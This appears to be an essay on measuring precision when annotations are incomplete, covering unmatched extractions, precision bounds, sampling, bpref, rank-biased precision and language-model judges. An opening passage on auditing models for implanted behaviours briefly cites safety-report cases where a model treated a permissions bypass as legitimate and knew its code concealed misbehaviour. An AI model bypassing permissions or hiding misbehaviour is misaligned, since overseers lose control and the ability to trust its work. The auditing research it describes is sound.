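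Ordinary models have many odd behaviours. From 4,714 prompts, CHIVE produced 1,408 investigations of unexpected behaviour in Gemma, a model nobody had altered for the purpose. Training a model to have one behaviour can also give it others. Counting every extra finding as an error would therefore repeat the closed-world assumption. But if extra findings are not penalised, an auditor could avoid ever missing a behaviour by naming all 14 kinds for every model.

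Success at this task may not carry over to natural behaviour either. Tools like those in the Gemma test have helped auditors find implanted habits, but Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves an obvious trace, such as a concept that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the prompt. The natural behaviours in their data mostly depended on something already in the prompt, and the tools rarely showed how it was connected to the behaviour. A language model that judged the autoencoder's descriptions found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims.

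### Checking some of the claims

Prompt edits could test an auditor's extra findings, or the separate claims in an explanation, one at a time. At about $2 per investigation, this is affordable for a sample. But each edit settles only the claim it tests. In another CHIVE case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in 30 of 30 responses when the show was first on the list, and in 4 of 30 when it was last. The model's written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason and missed the effect of position. However, this edit doesn't prove that popularity was irrelevant. Testing that would require putting an obscure show first.

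Karvonen and colleagues don't treat CHIVE's own written explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong even when the experiments behind them are sound. They also tried to score explanations directly, but found that models without special training often wrote longer explanations with more guesses, which can inflate scores based on recall. They therefore picked cases with one unambiguous cause and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Trained models improved on this measure, but it doesn't assess anything else the explanation says.

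Other evidence suggests that the rest mattered. The researchers gave the explanations to five models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The trained explanations helped the weakest of these models but made the strongest less accurate than with the conversation alone. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The claims that an edit can test are also not representative of the claims people make about models. In Karvonen and colleagues' examples from Anthropic's safety reports, investigators concluded that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" or knew that its code was concealing misbehaviour. The first conclusion is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it thought the bypass was illegitimate, but it is hard to design an edit that changes only this belief.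 An explainer could be right about parameter names nearly every time and still be unreliable about beliefs.

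## Why report false positives that nobody has judged?

Most benchmarks use ordinary documents that are incompletely annotated, so their designers have a list of unmatched extractions that nobody has judged. Some benchmarks, such as FEVEROUS, leave out precision for this reason. They could instead publish the number of unmatched extractions and state that these are unjudged. Four arguments support doing so, and they rest on different assumptions.

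### What the count is good for

The system that extracts all 80 sentences has perfect recall but 70 unmatched extractions. Those 70 could all be evidence only if every sentence in the document were evidence, so we can suspect padding without judging any of them. The count gives us less reason to suspect System B, because its 17 unmatched extractions could plausibly all be evidence that the annotators missed.

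*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which studies automatic checks of AI-written clinical notes, calls a detection rate without a false-alarm rate "uninterpretable". The score that gave the best signal of omissions in its tests raised an alarm on 98.7% of clean notes under the natural rule for using it. A rule that almost always raises an alarm will catch almost every omission. Conversely, *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out that scoring a model only on the share of its claims that are supported rewards it for saying little.

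The count also shows how much a user has to read. Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, object to recall as a measure of satisfaction because users don't know what the system left out. Users do notice how much it returned. System A gives them 12 sentences, or 2.4 for each marked one among them, and B gives them 24, or 3.4. Unmatched sentences add to the reading whether they are incorrect or correct but redundant. This argument only requires publishing the total number of extracted sentences, but anyone who also has the number of matches can subtract it to get the number of unmatched sentences.

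Comparing systems requires an assumption about the annotators. Let *k* be the number of extractions, *m* the number that match a mark and *u* the number that don't. With *c<sub>s</sub>* as the share of a system's correct extractions that carry a mark,

$$u = k - m = FP + (1-c_s)\,TP$$

If *c<sub>s</sub>* is the same for two systems, the ratio of their measured precisions equals the ratio of their true precisions. A's measured precision is 1.43 times B's, so its true precision is too. The raw counts of unmatched extractions are harder to compare, because a system that finds more evidence also has more unmarked evidence among them. But if the two systems also match the same number of marks, they have the same number of true positives, and any difference in *u* is a difference in errors. For example, a system that matched 7 marks, like B, but left 12 extractions unmatched instead of 17 would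 have made five fewer errors.

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, state a similar condition for search engines, that missing judgments don't harm comparisons if they change every system's score equally. In their experiments, however, large gaps in the judgments changed the order of systems. It is safer to assume equal values of *c<sub>s</sub>* for systems trained on the same marks, like the DocRED models, than for systems built in different ways.

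A final reason to report unmatched extractions is that annotators can use the list to decide where to look next, which takes far less work than rereading every document. The appendix to *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026), an audit of a document-based benchmark, lists every item on which the tested models agreed with each other and contradicted the answer key, along with the outcome of each review. Agreement between systems is a sensible way to decide what to check first, but systems can share a mistake, and a correct extraction that only one system made would be near the bottom of the list.

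### Two objections

Readers may take the count for a count of errors. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) shows how wrong that can be. Its researchers altered source passages to induce a particular false claim in some answers, then had language models check the answers for errors. If a model flagged an answer that had avoided the false claim, the labels made this a false positive. A human review of 25 such cases found that 22 of the answers contained some other real error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear. None was a genuine false alarm. (When a sample of *n* contains no cases, 3/*n* is a rough 95% upper limit on the true rate, so here it is about 12%.)

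Unmatched items can also turn out to be wrong. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a check of 100 query-document pairs, using documents that the benchmark did not list as relevant to any query. In half the pairs, the document was matched with the query whose words fitted it best. None of the 100 documents was relevant to its query. However, no system had picked these documents as good answers, so hidden positives are probably less common among them than among a system's extractions.

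Since the share of errors can vary this much, a report should call these items unmatched extractions, not false positives. It should relabel the measured precision too. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026), which compares machine and manual transcription of printed directories of doctors, says its precision and recall should be read as agreement with the manual sample. Measuring accuracy would require someone to resolve the differences by checking the original pages.

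The other objection is that the count penalizes a system for finding what annotators missed. Search researchers who rely on pooling face the same problem. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues call pooling inherently biased against systems that did not contribute to the pool. A new system that finds relevant documents in a new way gets no credit for them.

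Dropping the count, the usual remedy for such a bias, doesn't help the careful system much. Under recall alone, a system that finds unmarked evidence ties with one that pads its output with the same number of irrelevant sentences. It is better to report the count separately, so readers can see what remains to be checked, and to keep it out of any combined score. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports omissions and false additions separately and never pools them.

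Reporting unjudged false positives separately won't stop someone from sorting a leaderboard by their count, or developers from training a system to reduce it. Publishing the items lets the developers of a penalized system contest the result by pointing to the extractions that are correct. But hospital notes are private, and a public list of likely evidence could end up in the next system's training data. If the sentences are numbered, as in ArchEHR-QA, a list of those numbers would be enough for anyone with authorized access to the notes.

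### The range of possible precision

Without any judgments, an evaluator can still say how low or high precision could be. If the marks are correct, every matched extraction is right, and the unmatched ones could all be wrong or all be right:

$$\frac{m}{k} \ \le\ P \ \le\ 1, \qquad \text{width of the range} = \frac{u}{k}$$

In the 80-sentence document, A's precision is between 0.42 (5/12) and 1, and B's is between 0.29 (7/24) and 1. The true values, 0.83 and 0.58, are well inside these ranges. Because the ranges overlap, we can't tell from them which system is more precise, and the upper limit is 1 for every system. Still, reporting B's precision as 0.29 to 1 is more honest than reporting it as 0.29.

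Recall is no more certain than precision when its bounds are calculated the same way. If only A's matched extractions were correct, and all 68 sentences it left out were evidence, its recall would be 5/73 = 0.07. If all its extractions were correct, and it missed only the 5 marked sentences, its recall would be 12/17 = 0.71. Reporting recall as a single number, 0.50, assumes that the marks are a fair sample. An evaluator who leaves out precision because it is uncertain, but reports recall without comment, hides that assumption.

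When few items are in doubt, the range of possible precision can be narrow enough to rank systems. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, had language models extract facts from Wikipedia articles. They could not check between 10% and 19% of the facts, because these involved an entity that they could not match to one in the benchmark. They calculated precision twice, first counting all the unchecked facts as wrong and then counting them all as right. Precision was 0.461 to 0.588 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.259 to 0.414 for GPT-4.1, so Claude was ahead in either case. The range for one version of Qwen3.5-27B, 0.414 to 0.603, overlapped with Claude's, so those two could not be ranked.

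These ranges cover only facts the researchers could not check. A fact about known entities still counted as wrong if the benchmark didn't include it, so the upper limits are too low if annotators missed relations between those entities, as they often did in DocRED.

### Judging a random sample

Judging some of the unmatched extractions narrows the range quickly. Suppose System B processes 100 documents like the one in the example. It makes 2,400 extractions, of which 700 match a mark and 1,700 don't. The evaluator draws 100 of the 1,700 at random, and a qualified person finds that 41 are correct. Let *n* be the size of the sample and *p̂* the share of it that is correct. Then

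$$\hat P = \frac{m + u\,\hat p}{k}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} \approx \hat P \pm 1.96\,\frac{u}{k}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The estimate is (700 + 1,700 × 0.41)/2,400 = 0.58, with a margin of error of about 0.07. Judging a hundred extractions has narrowed the range from 0.29–1 to 0.51–0.65. This margin is smaller than the margin of about 0.10 on *p̂* because the method takes the marks as correct, so the matched extractions add no uncertainty. If some marks are wrong, as in the Kentucky pathology reports, the evaluator should sample the matched extractions too.

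Quadrupling the sample to 400 would halve the margin to 0.034, or reduce it to about 0.030 if the formula accounts for the sample being almost a quarter of the list. For most purposes, the first hundred judgments are by far the most useful.

The formula assumes that the judgments are independent. If the evaluator took all 17 unmatched extractions from each of six documents, the sample would be almost as large but less informative, because misreading one document may produce several wrong extractions. Even a correlation of 0.1 between judgments in the same document would widen the margin of error from 0.07 to about 0.11. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset extracted from hospital discharge summaries, avoids margins that are too narrow by treating each case as one unit. It calculates them from 10,000 resamples of whole cases, drawn at random with replacement from the 171 available.

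Some items will be impossible to judge. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* leaves ambiguous ones out of the denominator because the source text doesn't support a decision either way. This is reasonable, but it affects the estimated precision. Suppose that 41 of the 100 sampled extractions are correct, 49 are wrong and 10 are ambiguous. The estimated precision is 0.58 if the ambiguous ones count as wrong, 0.61 if they are left out and 0.65 if they count as correct. A report should give the number of ambiguous items so that readers can calculate these alternatives themselves.

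The judge should also not know which system made an extraction. *VERDICT* (2026) tested software that reads drawings of molecules in scientific papers. A chemist checked two separate samples of 200 labels, each with 100 from a high-confidence group and 100 from a lower-confidence group, without knowing the software's confidence in any label. Precision was 99.5% for the high-confidence group and 95.8% for the lower-confidence group. The latter figure was 24 percentage points higher than on an earlier set of papers with known answers. Precision measured on one collection can therefore be far off for another, and checking a sample directly may be the only way to find out. The review also found a type of error that the software's filters had missed.

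Sampling the extractions gives precision but not recall, because it can't reveal evidence that the system didn't extract. Exhaustively annotating a few whole documents gives both. For *Clinical Intent Extraction* (2026), which covers plans for future care in clinical notes, a trained annotator marked 24 notes from scratch without seeing the existing marks or any model's output, so the models' suggestions could not influence the new marks. The main test set could provide only a lower bound on precision. Against the 330 plans marked in these 24 notes, five models had a precision of 78% to 96% and a recall of 61% to 80%, though 24 notes are too few to separate models with similar scores. An evaluator who mainly doubts the precision will learn more per hour from a sample of extractions.

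### How search researchers treat unjudged documents

Researchers have developed two main ways to score a search engine's ranked list when nobody has judged some of the documents in it. One is to ignore those documents, and the other is to report how much they could change the score.

Buckley and Voorhees took the first approach with a measure called bpref. Let *R* be the number of documents judged relevant. For each relevant document *r*, bpref counts how many of the first *R* documents judged irrelevant, *n*, rank above it:

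$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1 - \frac{|n \text{ ranked higher than } r|}{R}\right)$$

Suppose a list has eight documents. The documents at ranks 1, 4, 6 and 8 are relevant, those at 3 and 7 are irrelevant, and nobody has judged those at 2 and 5. With *R* = 4, the relevant documents contribute 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, so bpref, the mean of these, is 0.75. If the unjudged documents counted as irrelevant, bpref would be 0.44.

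To test bpref, Buckley and Voorhees randomly deleted judgments from three large test collections and checked whether the order of the systems changed. They count two rankings as equivalent if Kendall's τ is above 0.9. A slightly modified bpref kept an equivalent ranking with half of the judgments in the noisiest collection, and with only a quarter in another. Most of the usual measures changed the order sooner. Since the deletions were random, the test doesn't show what happens when judgments are not missing at random. Buckley and Voorhees say that bpref is valid if a document's chance of having been judged doesn't depend on its relevance, and they caution that a novel system might break this assumption.

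For evidence extraction, bpref has a more basic problem. Annotators mark the evidence but don't usually mark sentences as *not* evidence, so there are no judged irrelevant items to count. Each marked sentence that a system extracts then contributes 1, and if missed sentences contribute nothing, bpref equals recall. Even with some negative judgments, adding unjudged items can't change the score. Buckley and Voorhees see this as a strength, but it also means that a system isn't penalized for padding its output with extra sentences until someone judges them.

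Moffat and Zobel's rank-biased precision, or RBP, takes the second approach. It models a user who looks at the first result and then moves on to each further one with probability *p*. In the notation of Park (2016), in *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the document at rank *i* is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and *U* is the set of unjudged ranks:

$$\text{RBP} = (1-p)\sum_i r_i\,p^{\,i-1}, \qquad \text{residual} = (1-p)\sum_{i \in U} p^{\,i-1}$$

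The lower bound treats every unjudged document as irrelevant, and adding the residual gives the upper bound. For the same list of eight and *p* = 0.8, the lower bound is 0.41 and the residual is 0.24, so the score could be from 0.41 to 0.65. Most of the residual comes from the document at rank 2, because users are more likely to see it than the ones below it. An evaluator with time for only one more judgment should judge that document.

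The residual also applies to evidence. A system's extractions usually have no order, so each gets the same weight, 1/*k*, and the residual becomes *u*/*k*, the width of the precision range given earlier.

The residual tends to disappear when researchers average over many queries. Park tries to preserve it by assuming that each unjudged document is relevant with the same probability *q*, which gives an expected value and a margin of error for the average. If the first ten documents of each list have been judged and *p* is 0.8, the rest can add at most 0.11 to the score, and with *q* = 0.2 they would be expected to add about 0.02. In simulations, systems that ranked relevant documents higher had less to gain from the unjudged ones, because most of the relevant documents were already at the top. So *q* varies with the quality of the system, and choosing it raises the same difficulty as choosing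 the share of unmarked sentences that are evidence.

*Estimating Measurement Uncertainty for Information Retrieval Effectiveness Metrics* (2018) is the clearest published support for reporting unjudged results. It found that *p*-values from significance tests were only weakly related to the size of the residual, which is how much a score could change if the unjudged documents were judged. A highly significant difference between two systems can therefore still depend on which unjudged documents are relevant. The paper recommends reporting a residual alongside every significance test in experiments of this kind. A confidence interval on measured precision has the same weakness, because adding documents narrows it without showing whether any unmatched extraction is correct.

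### Language models as judges

A language model could judge all 1,700 unmatched extractions at little cost. The task suits language models fairly well because it only requires checking whether a given sentence supports a given answer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that models are good at recognizing false additions to clinical notes but much worse at recognizing omissions.

Lin and colleagues used models in this way to check the facts that their benchmark, Re-DocRED, counted as wrong. Re-DocRED is a version of DocRED to which Tan and colleagues added missing relations. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither from the same family as the extractors, judged samples from each type of error. They rated 20.5% of Qwen's "wrong" facts and 15.8% of GPT-4.1's as supported by the document, although the benchmark didn't include them. Accepting these facts would raise Qwen's precision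 from 0.421 to 0.54 and GPT-4.1's from 0.307 to 0.42. With a third judge, GPT-6 Astra, the figures were similar, at 0.544 and 0.403.

No person checked these judgments. The judges agreed closely on whether a name was linked to the right entry in a knowledge base (Cohen's kappa of about 0.9), but much less on which relation held between two entities (0.45 and 0.39). They attributed another fifth of the "wrong" facts to a mismatch with the benchmark's conventions, such as using a general location relation where the benchmark uses one for administrative areas. Whether those are errors depends on how strictly one reads the definitions. Lin and colleagues therefore present the higher precision as a sensitivity calculation. A third model's agreement doesn't change that, since models can make the same mistakes.

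Comparisons with people suggest that models accept too much. In the D-MERIT check, where GPT-4 accepted too many passages, raters agreed with it on 84.7% of the pairs, compared with 94% agreement between two experts on a separate set of 400. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese search dataset, reports the same positive bias. It concludes that model judgments may be good enough for comparing systems on measures that reward placing relevant documents near the top, but are inadequate for comparing them on precision or recall over the first ten results. Asking the model for a rationale made the ranking of systems more stable but didn't reduce the bias. This is a problem for unmatched extractions, where the evaluator wants to measure precision.

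A small human sample can correct the bias. Suppose a model judges all 1,700 of B's unmatched extractions and accepts 51%, which would put precision at 0.65. A person then judges a random 100 of them, rejecting 12 that the model accepted and accepting 2 that it rejected. Let *a* be the share the model accepts overall, and let *h<sub>i</sub>* and *j<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the person and the model, respectively, accept item *i*. The corrected share is

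$$\hat p = a + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - j_i) = 0.51 + \frac{2-12}{100} = 0.41$$

Precision is again 0.58, but the margin of error falls modestly, from 0.07 to 0.05, because the human sample is now used only to estimate how often the model is wrong in each direction. Without the human sample, the model's 1,700 judgments would have given an estimate that looked precise but was 0.07 too high.

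### What to report

For System B and its 100 documents, with 1,000 marked sentences, a report could contain the following:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Extractions: total, matched and unmatched | 2,400, 700 and 1,700 |
| Recall of the marked evidence, labelled as agreement with the marks | 0.70 |
| Range of possible precision, if the marks are correct | 0.29 to 1 |
| Sample of unmatched extractions: size, number correct, number ambiguous | 100, 41 and 0 |
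| Estimated precision, with a 95% interval | 0.58 (0.51 to 0.65) |
| Who judged the sample, and whether they knew which system it came from | One specialist, who did not know |
| If a model judged: its errors in each direction against a human sample | 12 wrongly accepted and 2 wrongly rejected out of 100 |
| List of unmatched extractions, with any judgments so far | Document and sentence numbers |
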